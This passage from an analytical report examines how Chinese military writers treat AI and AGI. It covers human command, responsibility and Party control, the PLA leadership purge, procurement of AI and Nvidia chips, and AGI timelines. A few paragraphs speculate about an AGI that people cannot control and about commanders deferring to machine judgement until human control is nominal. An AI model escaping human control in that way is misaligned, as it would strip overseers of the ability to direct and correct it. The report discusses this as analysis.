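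*PLA Daily* founded that account. About two weeks before the criticism of Google, the newspaper had printed Gao and Chen's article on software that assigns targets and closes the kill chain, and Rong and Hu's advice to "boldly embrace" AGI. The criticism does not mention Chinese weapons. It also appeared in the same week that China's regulators announced an antitrust review of Google, so it was probably part of a wider dispute. The criticism may still be right, since Human Rights Watch, which has no reason to help the PLA, also accused Google of backtracking on its principles.

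NUDT researchers Pei, Shi and Huo used similar language in 2024, warning that "an individual hegemonic country", plainly the United States, would find it easier to intervene abroad once it had AI weapons in large numbers. Wang and colleagues quote this passage as a worry about adversaries, but it is also an argument about escalation, a subject on which they found little discussion. PLA authors may discuss escalation more readily when they can blame others for it.

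The clearest moral language comes from the Ministry of National Defense. In March 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Bin, answered a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* reports that the department had blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing to let its model be used in mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare. Jiang said that giving algorithms power over life and death would erode accountability and risk "technological runaway", and that the world of the film *The Terminator* could come true. In Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), he also said that people must control all such weapons. Jiang speaks for the ministry, so his reply has more authority than any of the essays, but it is evidence of what China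 wants foreigners to hear.

In her master's thesis *Silver Tongued*, Ellis (2026) tested whether China adjusts its language to its audience by coding 31 Chinese documents on autonomous weapons line by line, 15 written for international audiences and 16 for domestic ones. She concluded that China deliberately shows commitment to regulation abroad while keeping its freedom at home. The contrast is believable, but intention is harder to prove from 31 documents, because diplomats and military officers have different jobs and would write differently about these weapons even without coordination.

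The practice continues. On 6 December 2026 the PLA Air Force told representatives of more than 30 countries that it wanted the "sustained, sound and peaceful development" of unmanned intelligent technologies, according to Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026). Two days later *PLA Daily* published the article by Zhang, Zhu and Chen on how unmanned units could divide up their tasks and keep fighting without communications.

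### Is "technical or ethical" the right contrast?

The four descriptions do not belong to rival camps, as one scholar can present AI as an improvement, a revolution and a moral danger, depending on the point being made and whose AI it is. Shi Haiming of NUDT, who co-wrote the warning about the hegemonic country, has also said that AI will upgrade the entire military chain. The article containing the warning also predicts that unmanned swarms will become the "main actors" in war.

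"Technical or ethical" is also a poor contrast because both kinds of writer usually end up discussing control. An engineer wants the weapon to do what its operator intended, an ethicist wants a person to make the decision and answer for it, and the Party wants the weapon to obey its commands. Metcalf noticed that PLA discussions of moral principle tend to turn into discussions of how to control a system designed to act by itself. Keeping an officer in the loop seems to satisfy all three, so authors rarely have to say which reason matters most to them.

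The reasons for human control lead to different decisions when keeping that control would hinder a mission. Suppose the enemy jams the radio link to a swarm just before it reaches its target. An officer who wants people in the loop only because software makes mistakes could let a well-tested swarm carry on, but one who thinks a person must decide to kill would have to call off the attack, however good the software was. Zhang and Yang's argument points towards carrying on once the machines are good enough, while Hong's points towards calling off the attack.

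With AGI, keeping an officer in the loop might not satisfy anyone. If people cannot control a machine more intelligent than they are, engineers cannot fix the problem by repairing a fault, and the officer who nominally approves the machine's actions is not really deciding anything. The AMS specialists came close to stating this problem in 2019, and Rong and Hu stated it openly in 2025. Mayer's sentence may accurately summarize Guo's article, but it does not describe Rong and Hu's.

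## Why do Chinese military writers insist that a human commander decides?

PLA writers give three reasons for keeping an officer in charge of AI: only a person can bear responsibility for war, people rather than weapons determine the outcome of wars, and the Communist Party must command the army. Writers seldom separate these reasons because they usually lead to the same conclusion, but they would lead to different ones if a machine could do the commander's job.

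### Responsibility, people and the Party

*PLA Daily* contributors stress responsibility more than any other reason, according to Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University. One contributor wrote in 2025 that AI cannot settle who holds authority and who is responsible, because only a human commander can bear the risks of war. An army can demote or imprison an officer after a disastrous strike, and that threat gives officers a reason to be careful. Retraining or scrapping a faulty program may prevent another mistake, but it doesn't hold anyone responsible for the strike.

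Wu and Qiao had feared that so many people would share responsibility for a smart weapon that nobody would be accountable. Making the commander answerable in advance solves this problem in theory, but officers may then take the blame for faults in software that they did not write and cannot inspect.

The latest version of the argument mixes responsibility with ability. On 3 December 2026 a contributor to *PLA Daily* wrote that algorithms calculate fast, recognise patterns and handle masses of information, while people can understand complex situations, see into the nature of war, make value judgements and bear ultimate responsibility. A better machine might acquire the skill of understanding a situation, but bearing responsibility depends on a person's standing with superiors, courts and the public, not on skill.

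An article from New Year's Eve 2024 combined the same ideas. It called for human judgement to keep "accountability, creativity, and strategic adaptability" at the forefront, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Millennium Post's *‘AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield’* (2025) summarises its recommendation that commanders plan and AI execute under human oversight. This division of work is odd because much of the software that interests the PLA helps with planning, and critics of autonomous weapons most want a person present at the execution stage.

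The idea that people decide wars comes from Mao Zedong, who taught in his 1938 lectures *On Protracted War* that weapons are important but people are decisive. He was explaining how a poorly armed China could outlast Japan, so the principle originally encouraged the weaker side. Chinese military writers now apply it to an army with plenty of advanced weapons. A 2018 article in Lim's collection called the human the "leading factor" in war however far AI advances, and Zhang Long told naval readers that soldiers and ordinary people still decide the outcome.

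The Party's command of the army also goes back to Mao, who said that "the Party commands the gun". The Party's General Secretary chairs the CMC, a post that the Asia Society calls an essential source of power for China's top leader. The German research institute SWP writes in *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’* that loyalty to the Party shapes the whole PLA. On this view, letting a machine command troops would give it a power that belongs to the Party.

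Researchers at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations, where Rong and Hu work, have let an AI hold full command only in simulations, where it has no real troops to command. They built an AI commander that imitates the thinking of human commanders and gave it "supreme command authority" in large computer wargames. The EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* linked the project to a shortage of real commanders for simulations and reported that the researchers' 2024 paper affirmed the Party's command of the gun. The AI commander is not allowed to leave the laboratory, according to BGR's *Chinese scientists create the first AI military commander* (2024).

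### Counting the claim in PLA Daily

Lim searched the full text of more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 of them dealt with AI, command or Party control. Lim then used keywords and nearby phrases to find which of these explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it.

| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
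| Articles affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Affirmations per 100 AI articles | 4.7 | 6.1 | 1.3 times |

The claim has therefore spread somewhat faster than coverage of AI in general. Lim concludes that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced it, and the figures support that. They are weaker evidence that the PLA has become more insistent. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the share of those articles affirming human authority grew by only about an eighth. If the number of such articles slightly more than tripled, the share hardly changed. The newspaper's contributors may just be writing about command more often and repeating the usual line when they do.

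The ratio is also approximate because some of the 153 articles may not be among the 2,513. Keyword matches also don't show whether a writer firmly believes something or only used a phrase in passing. "Human-in-the-loop" counted as a match, for example, but a writer can use it to describe an early stage that the army will leave behind. Sheng, Liang and Song called people the "final arbiter" but predicted in the same article that humans would move out of the loop.

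Lim found almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders with AI. Exceptions include Li Minghai's 2019 prediction that AI might come to make strategic decisions alone. Iida's survey found that PLA theorists expect people and machines to decide together, but even Iida describes AI as taking command in some matters and officers in others.

The contributors rarely mention the Party when they defend the commander. Lim found that operational language, about battlefields and chains of command, was well over 20 times as common as language about Party control. Lim warns against reading too much into this, because professional duty and Party control are not separate in the PLA. An officer who defends the commander's authority in professional terms may also be protecting the officer corps from interference by software or politicians.

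The defence ministry's wording is also less exact in Chinese than in English. The Chinese text of its bilingual statement of March 2026 requires people to play the leading role (由人主导) in military uses of AI, but a person can lead an operation without controlling each weapon in it. The English text adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", a clause with no counterpart in the Chinese.

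### The "five incapables"

The same newspaper has long published complaints that many commanders are not good at commanding. The best known, the "five incapables" (五个不会), is that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, decide on an operation, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities* (Blasko 2019) cites a *PLA Daily* article of October 2015 as the source of the slogan and reports that 163 articles in the newspaper had used it by the end of 2018.

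That is about 41 articles a year, close to the 45 that Lim found affirming the commander's authority in 2018. Readers in the late 2010s therefore read that some commanders were incompetent about as often as they read that commanders were indispensable. The two messages are compatible if a commander's authority comes from responsibility rather than skill, but they are much harder to reconcile if commanders are supposed to decide because people have better judgement than machines.

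Blasko, a retired US Army officer, believes the PLA uses these slogans to address its own personnel, not to deceive foreigners. The PLA responded mainly with training. In the summer of 2018 the army, navy, air force and rocket force all held sessions for senior officers on the five incapables. Another slogan, the "three whethers", concerned loyalty as well as ability. It stood for whether the armed forces could always uphold the Party's absolute leadership, whether they could win, and whether their commanders could lead.

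In the original Chinese, which Blasko quotes in a footnote, the commanders fail at these tasks once they are separated from their headquarters staff (离开了机关), a condition his English version leaves out. An officer who can't decide without a staff might do better with AI software in that role, but would then depend on the software just as heavily. If an enemy jammed the connection, the officer would again be unable to decide.

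The PLA and related forces are building such assistants. In July 2026 a reporter for *PLA Daily* visited a unit upgrading the algorithms of its "digital staff officer" (数智参谋). According to Defense One, a laboratory at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that also answers to the CMC, has developed "Aiwu LLM+", which uses large language models to help plan tasks inside command systems. NDU Press describes PLA writers who expect AI decision-making to develop in phases, beginning with a model that commanders can ask about similar past wars.

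Speed is another reason to rely on machines. A contributor to *PLA Daily* wrote in May 2021 that decisions based only on a commander's experience already looked "dull and slow" given the amount of battlefield data. In the RAND survey, Wang and colleagues suggest watching whether the PLA uses more advanced AI to make up for its commanders' weaknesses. They also found PLA writers worrying that decision-makers know too little about AI. The officers who most need AI's help may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

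### The purge of the high command

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two officers at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. According to Blasko, Zhang complained in 2009 that the PLA had not fought for many years and was falling further behind foreign armies. The Party expelled both men in September. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) gives "serious discipline and law violations" as the only reason.

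Five of the six officers Xi appointed to the CMC in 2022 are no longer on it. The sixth, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that permanent appointees hold barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts, while acting officers fill nearly half.

Lim thinks the purge and the turn to AI both come from Xi's doubts about the army's ability to fight. The purge removes commanders he distrusts, and AI might compensate for their absence. Part of this argument comes from a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They concluded that China's leaders might use AI decision-support systems to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim adds that the PLA's own newspaper rejects substituting AI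 for commanders, so Xi would be imposing the change on an institution that has spent years defending human command.

The idea that AI could help with disloyalty as well as incompetence predates the January announcement. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggested that if high-level corruption continued, the leadership could seek AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers. However, Nouwens thought such systems were a long way off, and listed political risk, bias, unreliability and a lack of trustworthy data among the obstacles.

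The timing counts against the strongest version of Lim's argument. Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017, and the current military anti-corruption campaign began in mid-2023. The purge can't explain why the PLA took up AI, though it may have made AI more attractive. Lim cites no statement by Xi that machines should make up for commanders. The assistants now in development also wouldn't replace the purged officers. A digital staff officer that works out how to move armoured columns can save a major some time, but it can't advise Xi on whether the army is ready for war, as a CMC vice chairman has to.

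There are several other explanations for the purge:

- **Corruption.** This is close to the official account. The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China’s army* (2026) describes a sprawling campaign against graft and the country's biggest military purge in half a century. If corruption is the main problem, Xi needs honest officers more than he needs software.
- **A dispute over modernization.** Some analysts, Lim reports, think Zhang and Liu clashed with Xi by arguing that political deadlines could not produce an army able to fight jointly. AI might then appeal to Xi as a short cut.
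- **Poor performance.** Analysts think Xi's wider crackdown on officials now covers underperformers as well as the corrupt, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). That would fit the years of complaints about commanders, although the analysts were not discussing these generals in particular.
- **The system itself.** Rob Pierce argues that Chinese politics constantly generates new reasons to purge. On this account the next set of generals will be no safer, and any need to compensate for missing commanders will be permanent.

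Analysts also disagree about how long the damage will last. Joel Wuthnow considers the disruption temporary and worries more about the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders may have less standing to resist Xi's optimism about war. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands by August, though acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts. If the rebuilding succeeds, the PLA may replace the commanders it lost before it has an AI that could do their job.

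Events since August have supported Lim's claim that Xi could tolerate the vacancies on the CMC. Lim inferred this from the delay in filling them, since a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee would be enough to do so. The committee met for four days in October. It promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, but he remained the only member of the CMC besides Xi, ABC News reported.

### False reports and the software that reads them

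Lim also doubts substitution because the data may be unreliable. Suppose only 60 of a brigade's 100 missile launchers work, but its commander reports 90 because two superiors have lost their jobs over poor readiness. If ten brigades do the same, planning software will count 900 working launchers when there are only 600, and it may recommend an attack that the army can't carry out. An experienced general might discount the figure, knowing that brigades exaggerate. The software could learn to do this too, but only if someone had recorded the true numbers.

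Lim applies the argument only to systems that rely on human reports, such as those that assess readiness, logistics or personnel. A target classifier trained on drone images should not be affected. The danger is therefore greatest in the systems that might compensate for weak commanders.

*PLA Daily* contributors discuss data for AI and data fabrication separately. Lim found about 340 articles linking AI to the quality or management of data, with the annual count rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The term for data fabrication (数据造假) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, and new CMC disciplinary regulations at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". But Lim found no article arguing that frightened officers might file false reports and that military AI would then learn from them. The writers may not have noticed the connection, or they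 may know that they can't publish an argument that blames Xi's campaign.

False reporting predates the purge, though fear probably makes it worse. Blasko describes the "problem show" (问题秀), which the PLA identified in early 2015. Commanders had realised that their superiors wanted them to find problems in training, so some reported the same familiar problems each time to look diligent. FPRI (2025), an American research institute, warned before the latest removals that subordinates filter intelligence to suit the leadership, which could give Xi a false sense of readiness.

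A *PLA Daily* contributor came close to this subject on 5 November 2026, writing that AI has embedded uncertainty less visibly in every link of the chain rather than removing it from command. That is a good reason to keep an experienced person at the end of the chain, but it is less useful if there are no experienced people left.

### If the assistant judged as well as the commander

AGI would affect the reasons for human command in different ways. An assistant that could understand a battle, anticipate the enemy and invent a plan as well as a good general could would remove the argument that human commanders are more competent. PLA writers who defend the commander because AI lacks creativity rely on a weakness that engineers are trying to fix. Rong and Hu had already accepted that language models can be original.

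Mao's principle that people decide wars could hold in almost any circumstances, depending on how it is interpreted. The contributor who called unaided commanders slow also wrote in *PLA Daily* in 2021 that abilities derived from data, models and algorithms would embody "the ultimate contest of human intelligence". If a machine's victory counts as a victory for the people who built it, then people will always decide wars. But the principle then gives no reason for a commander to make the decision, because the people who decide the war could be programmers.

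With AGI, the argument from responsibility would still hold, because a machine can't stand trial in a way that would satisfy the victims of its mistakes, however well it reasons. But human command might become a formality in practice. If an AGI's advice had proved better than a general's own judgement in every exercise for a year, a general who followed it and lost could point to that record, while one who overruled it and lost would have no excuse. Most generals would learn to follow the advice, so the machine would be making the judgements even though the generals still signed the orders and bore the responsibility.

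The Party's need to control the military could be a reason for or against letting an AGI make command decisions. A reliably obedient AGI would appeal to the Party more than the generals it keeps expelling, because the system would take no bribes, join no faction and have no ambitions of its own. But an AGI that people could not control would be an armed force outside the Party's command. The Party therefore has a strong interest in whether anyone can align such a system and whose instructions it would follow. The people who set those instructions would gain much of the power that generals have now, so the Party would have to watch them just as closely.

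Responsibility and Party control both require a person somewhere in the chain of command, but not at every level, and that person could be far from the fighting. Lim suggests that Xi may already see the CMC as increasingly ceremonial, because operational authority runs through him and his personal staff. SWP notes that his centralisation of power conflicts with the PLA's doctrine of mission command, under which superiors set the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. With a capable and obedient AGI, Xi could give an order that software passed to the air-defence battery with no officer in between. A human commander would still have made the decision and be responsible for it, and the Party would still control the military.

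## Does the Chinese military have a programme or a timetable for AGI?

No public document shows that the PLA is trying to build AGI or has set a date for having it. Public documents leave out classified work, though. Several Chinese companies and civilian institutes say openly that they want AGI, and outsiders have to work from that civilian record and from what the PLA is known to buy.

### Does the Chinese state want AGI?

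Kyle Chan and Matthew Johnson, who read the official references to general AI differently, also disagree about what the state is doing. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan argues that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, on adoption and on putting AI into physical products such as cars, phones and robots. They talk less about AGI as a turning point in history than American companies do, with exceptions such as Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba. Chan attributes this partly to government policy, which steers companies towards adoption, and partly to American export controls, which leave them short of chips.

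Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, argues that the Party wants both to apply AI and to pursue AGI. In Johnson's account, widespread use of AI brings growth and political support, while breakthroughs in general models would give China a technology that foreigners could not withhold.

Johnson is right that pursuing AGI is compatible with promoting the adoption of existing AI. A government that wanted AGI would probably also want its factories to use existing AI, but Beijing would promote the same policies if it only wanted better software, so its emphasis on adoption doesn't count for or against an AGI goal. Stronger evidence would be a commitment that made sense only if AGI were the aim, such as a budget for building it, an institution ordered to build it, or a deadline.

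The AI+ plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for 2027 and 2030, but they apply to smart devices, AI agents and similar products, not to AGI. Johnson thinks the plan in effect made "applied AGI" a benchmark of national modernization. But a factory could count towards the target by using an agent that reorders spare parts, even if the agent could do nothing else.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which came out five months after Johnson's article, is better evidence for Johnson's side. Its clause on exploring paths to 通用人工智能 is ambiguous. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian points out that the next sentence deals separately with general-purpose large models, and concludes that the planners meant AGI. This is a good argument, though the second sentence may repeat the first, as happens in long plans with many drafters.

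Even if Qian is right, the commitment to AGI is slight. The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, by Martin Chorzempa's count in DigiChina's forum, but it gives AGI only one clause. In the same forum, Johanna Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI, and infers that officials regard it as a longer-term goal. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested in AGI but have not organised policy around it.

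### The companies and institutes that do

Companies and scientists are more ambitious about AGI. Liang said in 2025 that DeepSeek had bet on three routes to it: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that can handle several kinds of input. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), describes a loop. Engineers first build a model that understands language, images and the physical world, then give it a body so that it can act. The model uses the result of each action as a training signal and updates itself before it acts again. Zhang said this in an interview shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public, so some of it may be salesmanship. But Qian finds parts of the same loop in statements by other founders, academics and state laboratories.

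Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) examine the physical half of this idea in *China's Embodied AI*. They find that China is embracing embodied AI, meaning AI in machines such as robots and drones, both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. Of the civilian routes to AGI, this one comes closest to the PLA's own interests, because armies want robots and drones regardless of their views on AGI. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, mention military procurement documents for DJI drones and Unitree robotic dogs. But buying a robotic dog to carry a camera does not advance AGI or complete Zhang's loop unless someone uses data from the dog's patrols to train a general model.

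Chinese organisations may also do work that leads towards AGI without mentioning AGI. Qian gives the example of MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial. In February 2026 it reported that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. At the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, an AI system found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Many researchers at American labs expect AGI to come from AI that improves AI in this way, but neither Chinese organisation described its work in those terms. A military laboratory could also do such work without calling it AGI, which makes the lack of PLA documents about an AGI project weaker evidence that no project exists.

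Little of this civilian record concerns defence. The State Council, which issued the AI+ plan, directs ministries and provinces, while the PLA answers to the CMC. Liang and Zhang Peng speak for their companies. Johnson makes the strongest case that AGI is a state goal, but mentions the armed forces only in passing, predicting that "political-military integration" will be among the Party priorities that shape frontier research.

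### How far computing power limits China

Building AGI would take a great deal of computing power, and China has less of it than the United States. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Chan expects Chinese developers to lag on computing power for the foreseeable future, unless export controls or China's chip industry change significantly.

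Inefficient use of AI chips makes the shortage worse. Kendra Schaefer writes in DigiChina's forum that many Chinese state companies and agencies compete for scarce chips to run their own small data centres, which use them less efficiently than a large cloud provider would. By the measure Schaefer cites, about 28 per cent of Chinese organisations' computing has moved to the cloud, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. The new five-year plan would pool computing power nationally and send work to data centres with spare capacity.

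Chinese labs have still stayed close to the leaders. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, finds that they have narrowed the gap with the top Western language models, partly because they publish their models for anyone to use and improve. Chan cites DeepSeek's V3.2, which nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may partly explain this progress. It helps labs keep up but is a poor way to take the lead, because somebody else has to build the stronger model first. If AGI requires the very largest training runs, China is more likely to reach it second than first.

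One decision by Beijing suggests that its leaders do not expect AGI very soon. In December 2025 the US government opened a route for exporting Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. According to Chan, Beijing then limited imports to favour its domestic chip industry. If China's leaders expected AGI within a year or two and thought it would decide the competition, they would probably have allowed in every chip on offer. The limits make more sense if they expect a long contest, in which domestic chip production matters more than a foreign supply that Washington can cut off.

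### What the PLA buys

The PLA posts many of its tenders and contracts online, probably in part to attract companies that have never worked for it. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract, and looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more.

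Most of the top suppliers were state-owned arms companies and universities with long military ties. But 243 of the 338 suppliers were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, although state-owned companies' contracts were worth over four times as much on average.

The 2,090 notices that give a value add up to $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 a contract. The four American companies plan to spend more than a thousand times that total in 2026 alone. The comparison is rough, because the American figure includes data centres for commercial customers and the Chinese figure covers only part of what the PLA buys. Still, contracts of this size are too small to pay for training a leading AI model.

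The PLA's purchases of AI are growing fairly steadily. It published 1,039 AI procurement notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20 per cent, though McFaul and colleagues put the rise at 16 per cent.

iFlytek Digital, a company with close ties to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech and translation system and one for decision-support software. Northwestern Polytechnical University received almost $167,000 for a system in which people and machines share control of decisions. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to model how a swarm of underwater drones could reorganise its mission. Most of these projects would belong to the enabling stage in Sheng, Liang and Song's scheme, and the underwater swarm perhaps to the restructuring stage.

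The PLA's requests for proposals give more detail about what a unit wants than its award notices, which are often terse. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 of these requests from the same two years and concentrates on command, communications, intelligence and targeting. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to predict social unrest from news and social media.

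Of these requests, perhaps the closest to general AI is one for "general and domain-specific intelligent models" that would work together on video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. But the unit wanted to combine large models and did not ask anyone to invent a more intelligent one.

Many of the requests had small budgets and gave the supplier only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting, trying many ideas and expecting some to fail. This is a sensible way to find out what existing AI can do for an army, but a project to build AGI would need years of work and a large, stable budget.

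Both studies rely on public documents, so they can't rule out a classified AGI programme, which would not advertise for bids. They also can't show how far the public projects got. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any requested system worked or whether units adopted it.

### Other people's models

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, PLA units began asking for the company's models by name. In March, a unit in Anhui province requested a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent penetration". In August, another unit requested a DeepSeek model to translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. McFaul and Bresnick describe both requests, along with one for controlling a group of unmanned vehicles and another for "psychological attack" systems. This is general-purpose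 AI in the sense that one company's models are supposed to do all these jobs.

These requests are a small part of the PLA's purchasing. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. The platform where they appeared posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

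In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that the Chinese military had also explored Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) describes plans to run such models on isolated internal networks, where they would help write software and power AI agents. Some other uses were routine, such as generating medical records.

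PLA researchers have doubts about these models. Jamestown cites experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy who thought R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles and found that another DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable or over-aggressive advice about targets. Other analysts worried about leaks of data and code. Supporters, some of them at NUDT, valued DeepSeek because it could run on less advanced Chinese chips. The two sides were arguing about cost and reliability, which they could do without taking a view on whether DeepSeek will lead to AGI.

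The House committees also reported that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had made several visits to the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a company that aims to build AGI, most recently in August 2026. What they discussed is unknown. They might have wanted to learn how close Zhipu was to AGI, but a cyber unit would have more immediate reasons to visit a company whose models write code.

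McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial labs, not the government, develop China's most capable models. The PLA is therefore mostly a customer, and its access to more general AI depends more on the companies' progress than on any military schedule. Luong notes that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so a PLA unit can often download a model and adapt it without paying or dealing with the company.

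The PLA could acquire AGI without having a programme to build it. If a Chinese company built an AGI and published the weights, the PLA could have it the same day, as could every other army with enough chips to run it. If the company kept the weights private, the PLA would have to ask for access, and a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse.

### A few Nvidia chips at a time

The PLA's requests for chips also suggest that it mostly runs and adapts models. In May 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips so that it could use DeepSeek and Qwen models in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Sixteen H100s are plenty for running models of the size it named, but American companies train their largest models on clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Chan.

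In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese universities with military ties had been trying to obtain Nvidia H200 chips since at least June 2025. Some approached brokers, and others tried to rent the chips' computing power. In many cases they wanted relatively few chips. According to a later report, from August, at least seven military-linked university laboratories had sought advanced Nvidia chips, including ones at Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University.

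The Chinese military was seeking American chips well before the H200. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, more than 540 of which named particular AI chips. Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026) traced a supply network of 374 companies, some of them shell companies. Such a network may be a reliable way to equip many small laboratories, but assembling one enormous cluster through it would be awkward.

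Nvidia disputes that the PLA depends on its products, and told The New York Times that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". Nvidia has a reason to play down any dependence, because it wants to sell to China. But the newspaper also took the modest numbers as a sign that the military relies at least partly on Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. If the PLA were training a very large model on Huawei's chips, records of Nvidia purchases would not show it.

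### What the PLA has promised, and by when

Chinese leaders have given the PLA three main dates. It should meet a set of centenary goals by 2027, the hundredth anniversary of its founding, basically complete its modernization by 2035, and be a "world-class" force by the middle of the century. The civilian AI+ plan has its own dates, two of which fall in the same years.

| Date | Goal for the PLA | AI+ goal |
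|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Meet the centenary goals | 70 per cent adoption |
| 2030 | Make "decisive progress" towards the 2035 goal | 90 per cent adoption |
| 2035 | Basically complete modernization | An intelligent economy and society |
| Mid-century | Become a world-class force | None |

None of these goals mentions AGI. The centenary is less than eight months away and China does not have AGI, so the PLA can hardly have planned on having it by then. In March 2026 a military spokesman listed intelligentization among the priorities for defence spending for the first time, alongside mechanization and informatization. Explaining the change to *Global Times* (2026), military expert Zhang Junshe said that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization and made important progress with informatization, but had only just begun intelligentization.

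Chinese leaders will decide what counts as basically modern under the 2035 goal. They could declare success once the military has better networks, more drones and dependable decision-support software.

"World-class" is different because it depends on how the PLA compares with other militaries. If American forces had AGI by 2050 and the PLA did not, Xi's successors would struggle to call the PLA world-class, however well it had carried out its plans. The mid-century goal could therefore come to depend on AGI, but only if another country developed it first. Rong and Hu reason similarly when they advise studying AGI so as not to fall behind.

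### "Gradually", or by 2027?

Some readers believe that Xi has set a much nearer deadline. *China Accelerates AI Integration in Military Modernization* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, states that Xi wants an "intelligent military system" by 2027. The entry is about Xi's remarks to the Politburo on 30 July. Its text is labelled as AI-generated, and the page carries a warning that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views.

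Xinhua's Chinese report of the remarks gives no such deadline. Near the beginning, Xi calls on the PLA to achieve its centenary goals on schedule and to make decisive progress towards basic modernization during the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. Several paragraphs later, in a passage on combat power, he tells the PLA to 逐步构建智能化军事体系, "gradually build an intelligentized military system". The Chinese report does not mention 2027, and Xinhua's English version adds the year only to explain the centenary.

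The OECD's software probably attached a year from one passage to the system mentioned in another. Reuters' *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026) mentioned the call for an intelligent military system without giving a date. In August a defence ministry spokesman said again that China would build the system "gradually", according to RT en Español's *China acelerará la integración de la IA en sus Fuerzas Armadas* (2026).

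With a 2027 deadline, Xi would be asking the PLA to finish in about a year something that Zhang Junshe had described in March as barely started. The word "gradually" fits much better with the small contracts and short experiments in the procurement records. Xi also told the Politburo that the system needs two things, unmanned technologies and information networks, and the PLA can buy both without waiting for AGI.

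## How much risk are Chinese military writers prepared to accept?

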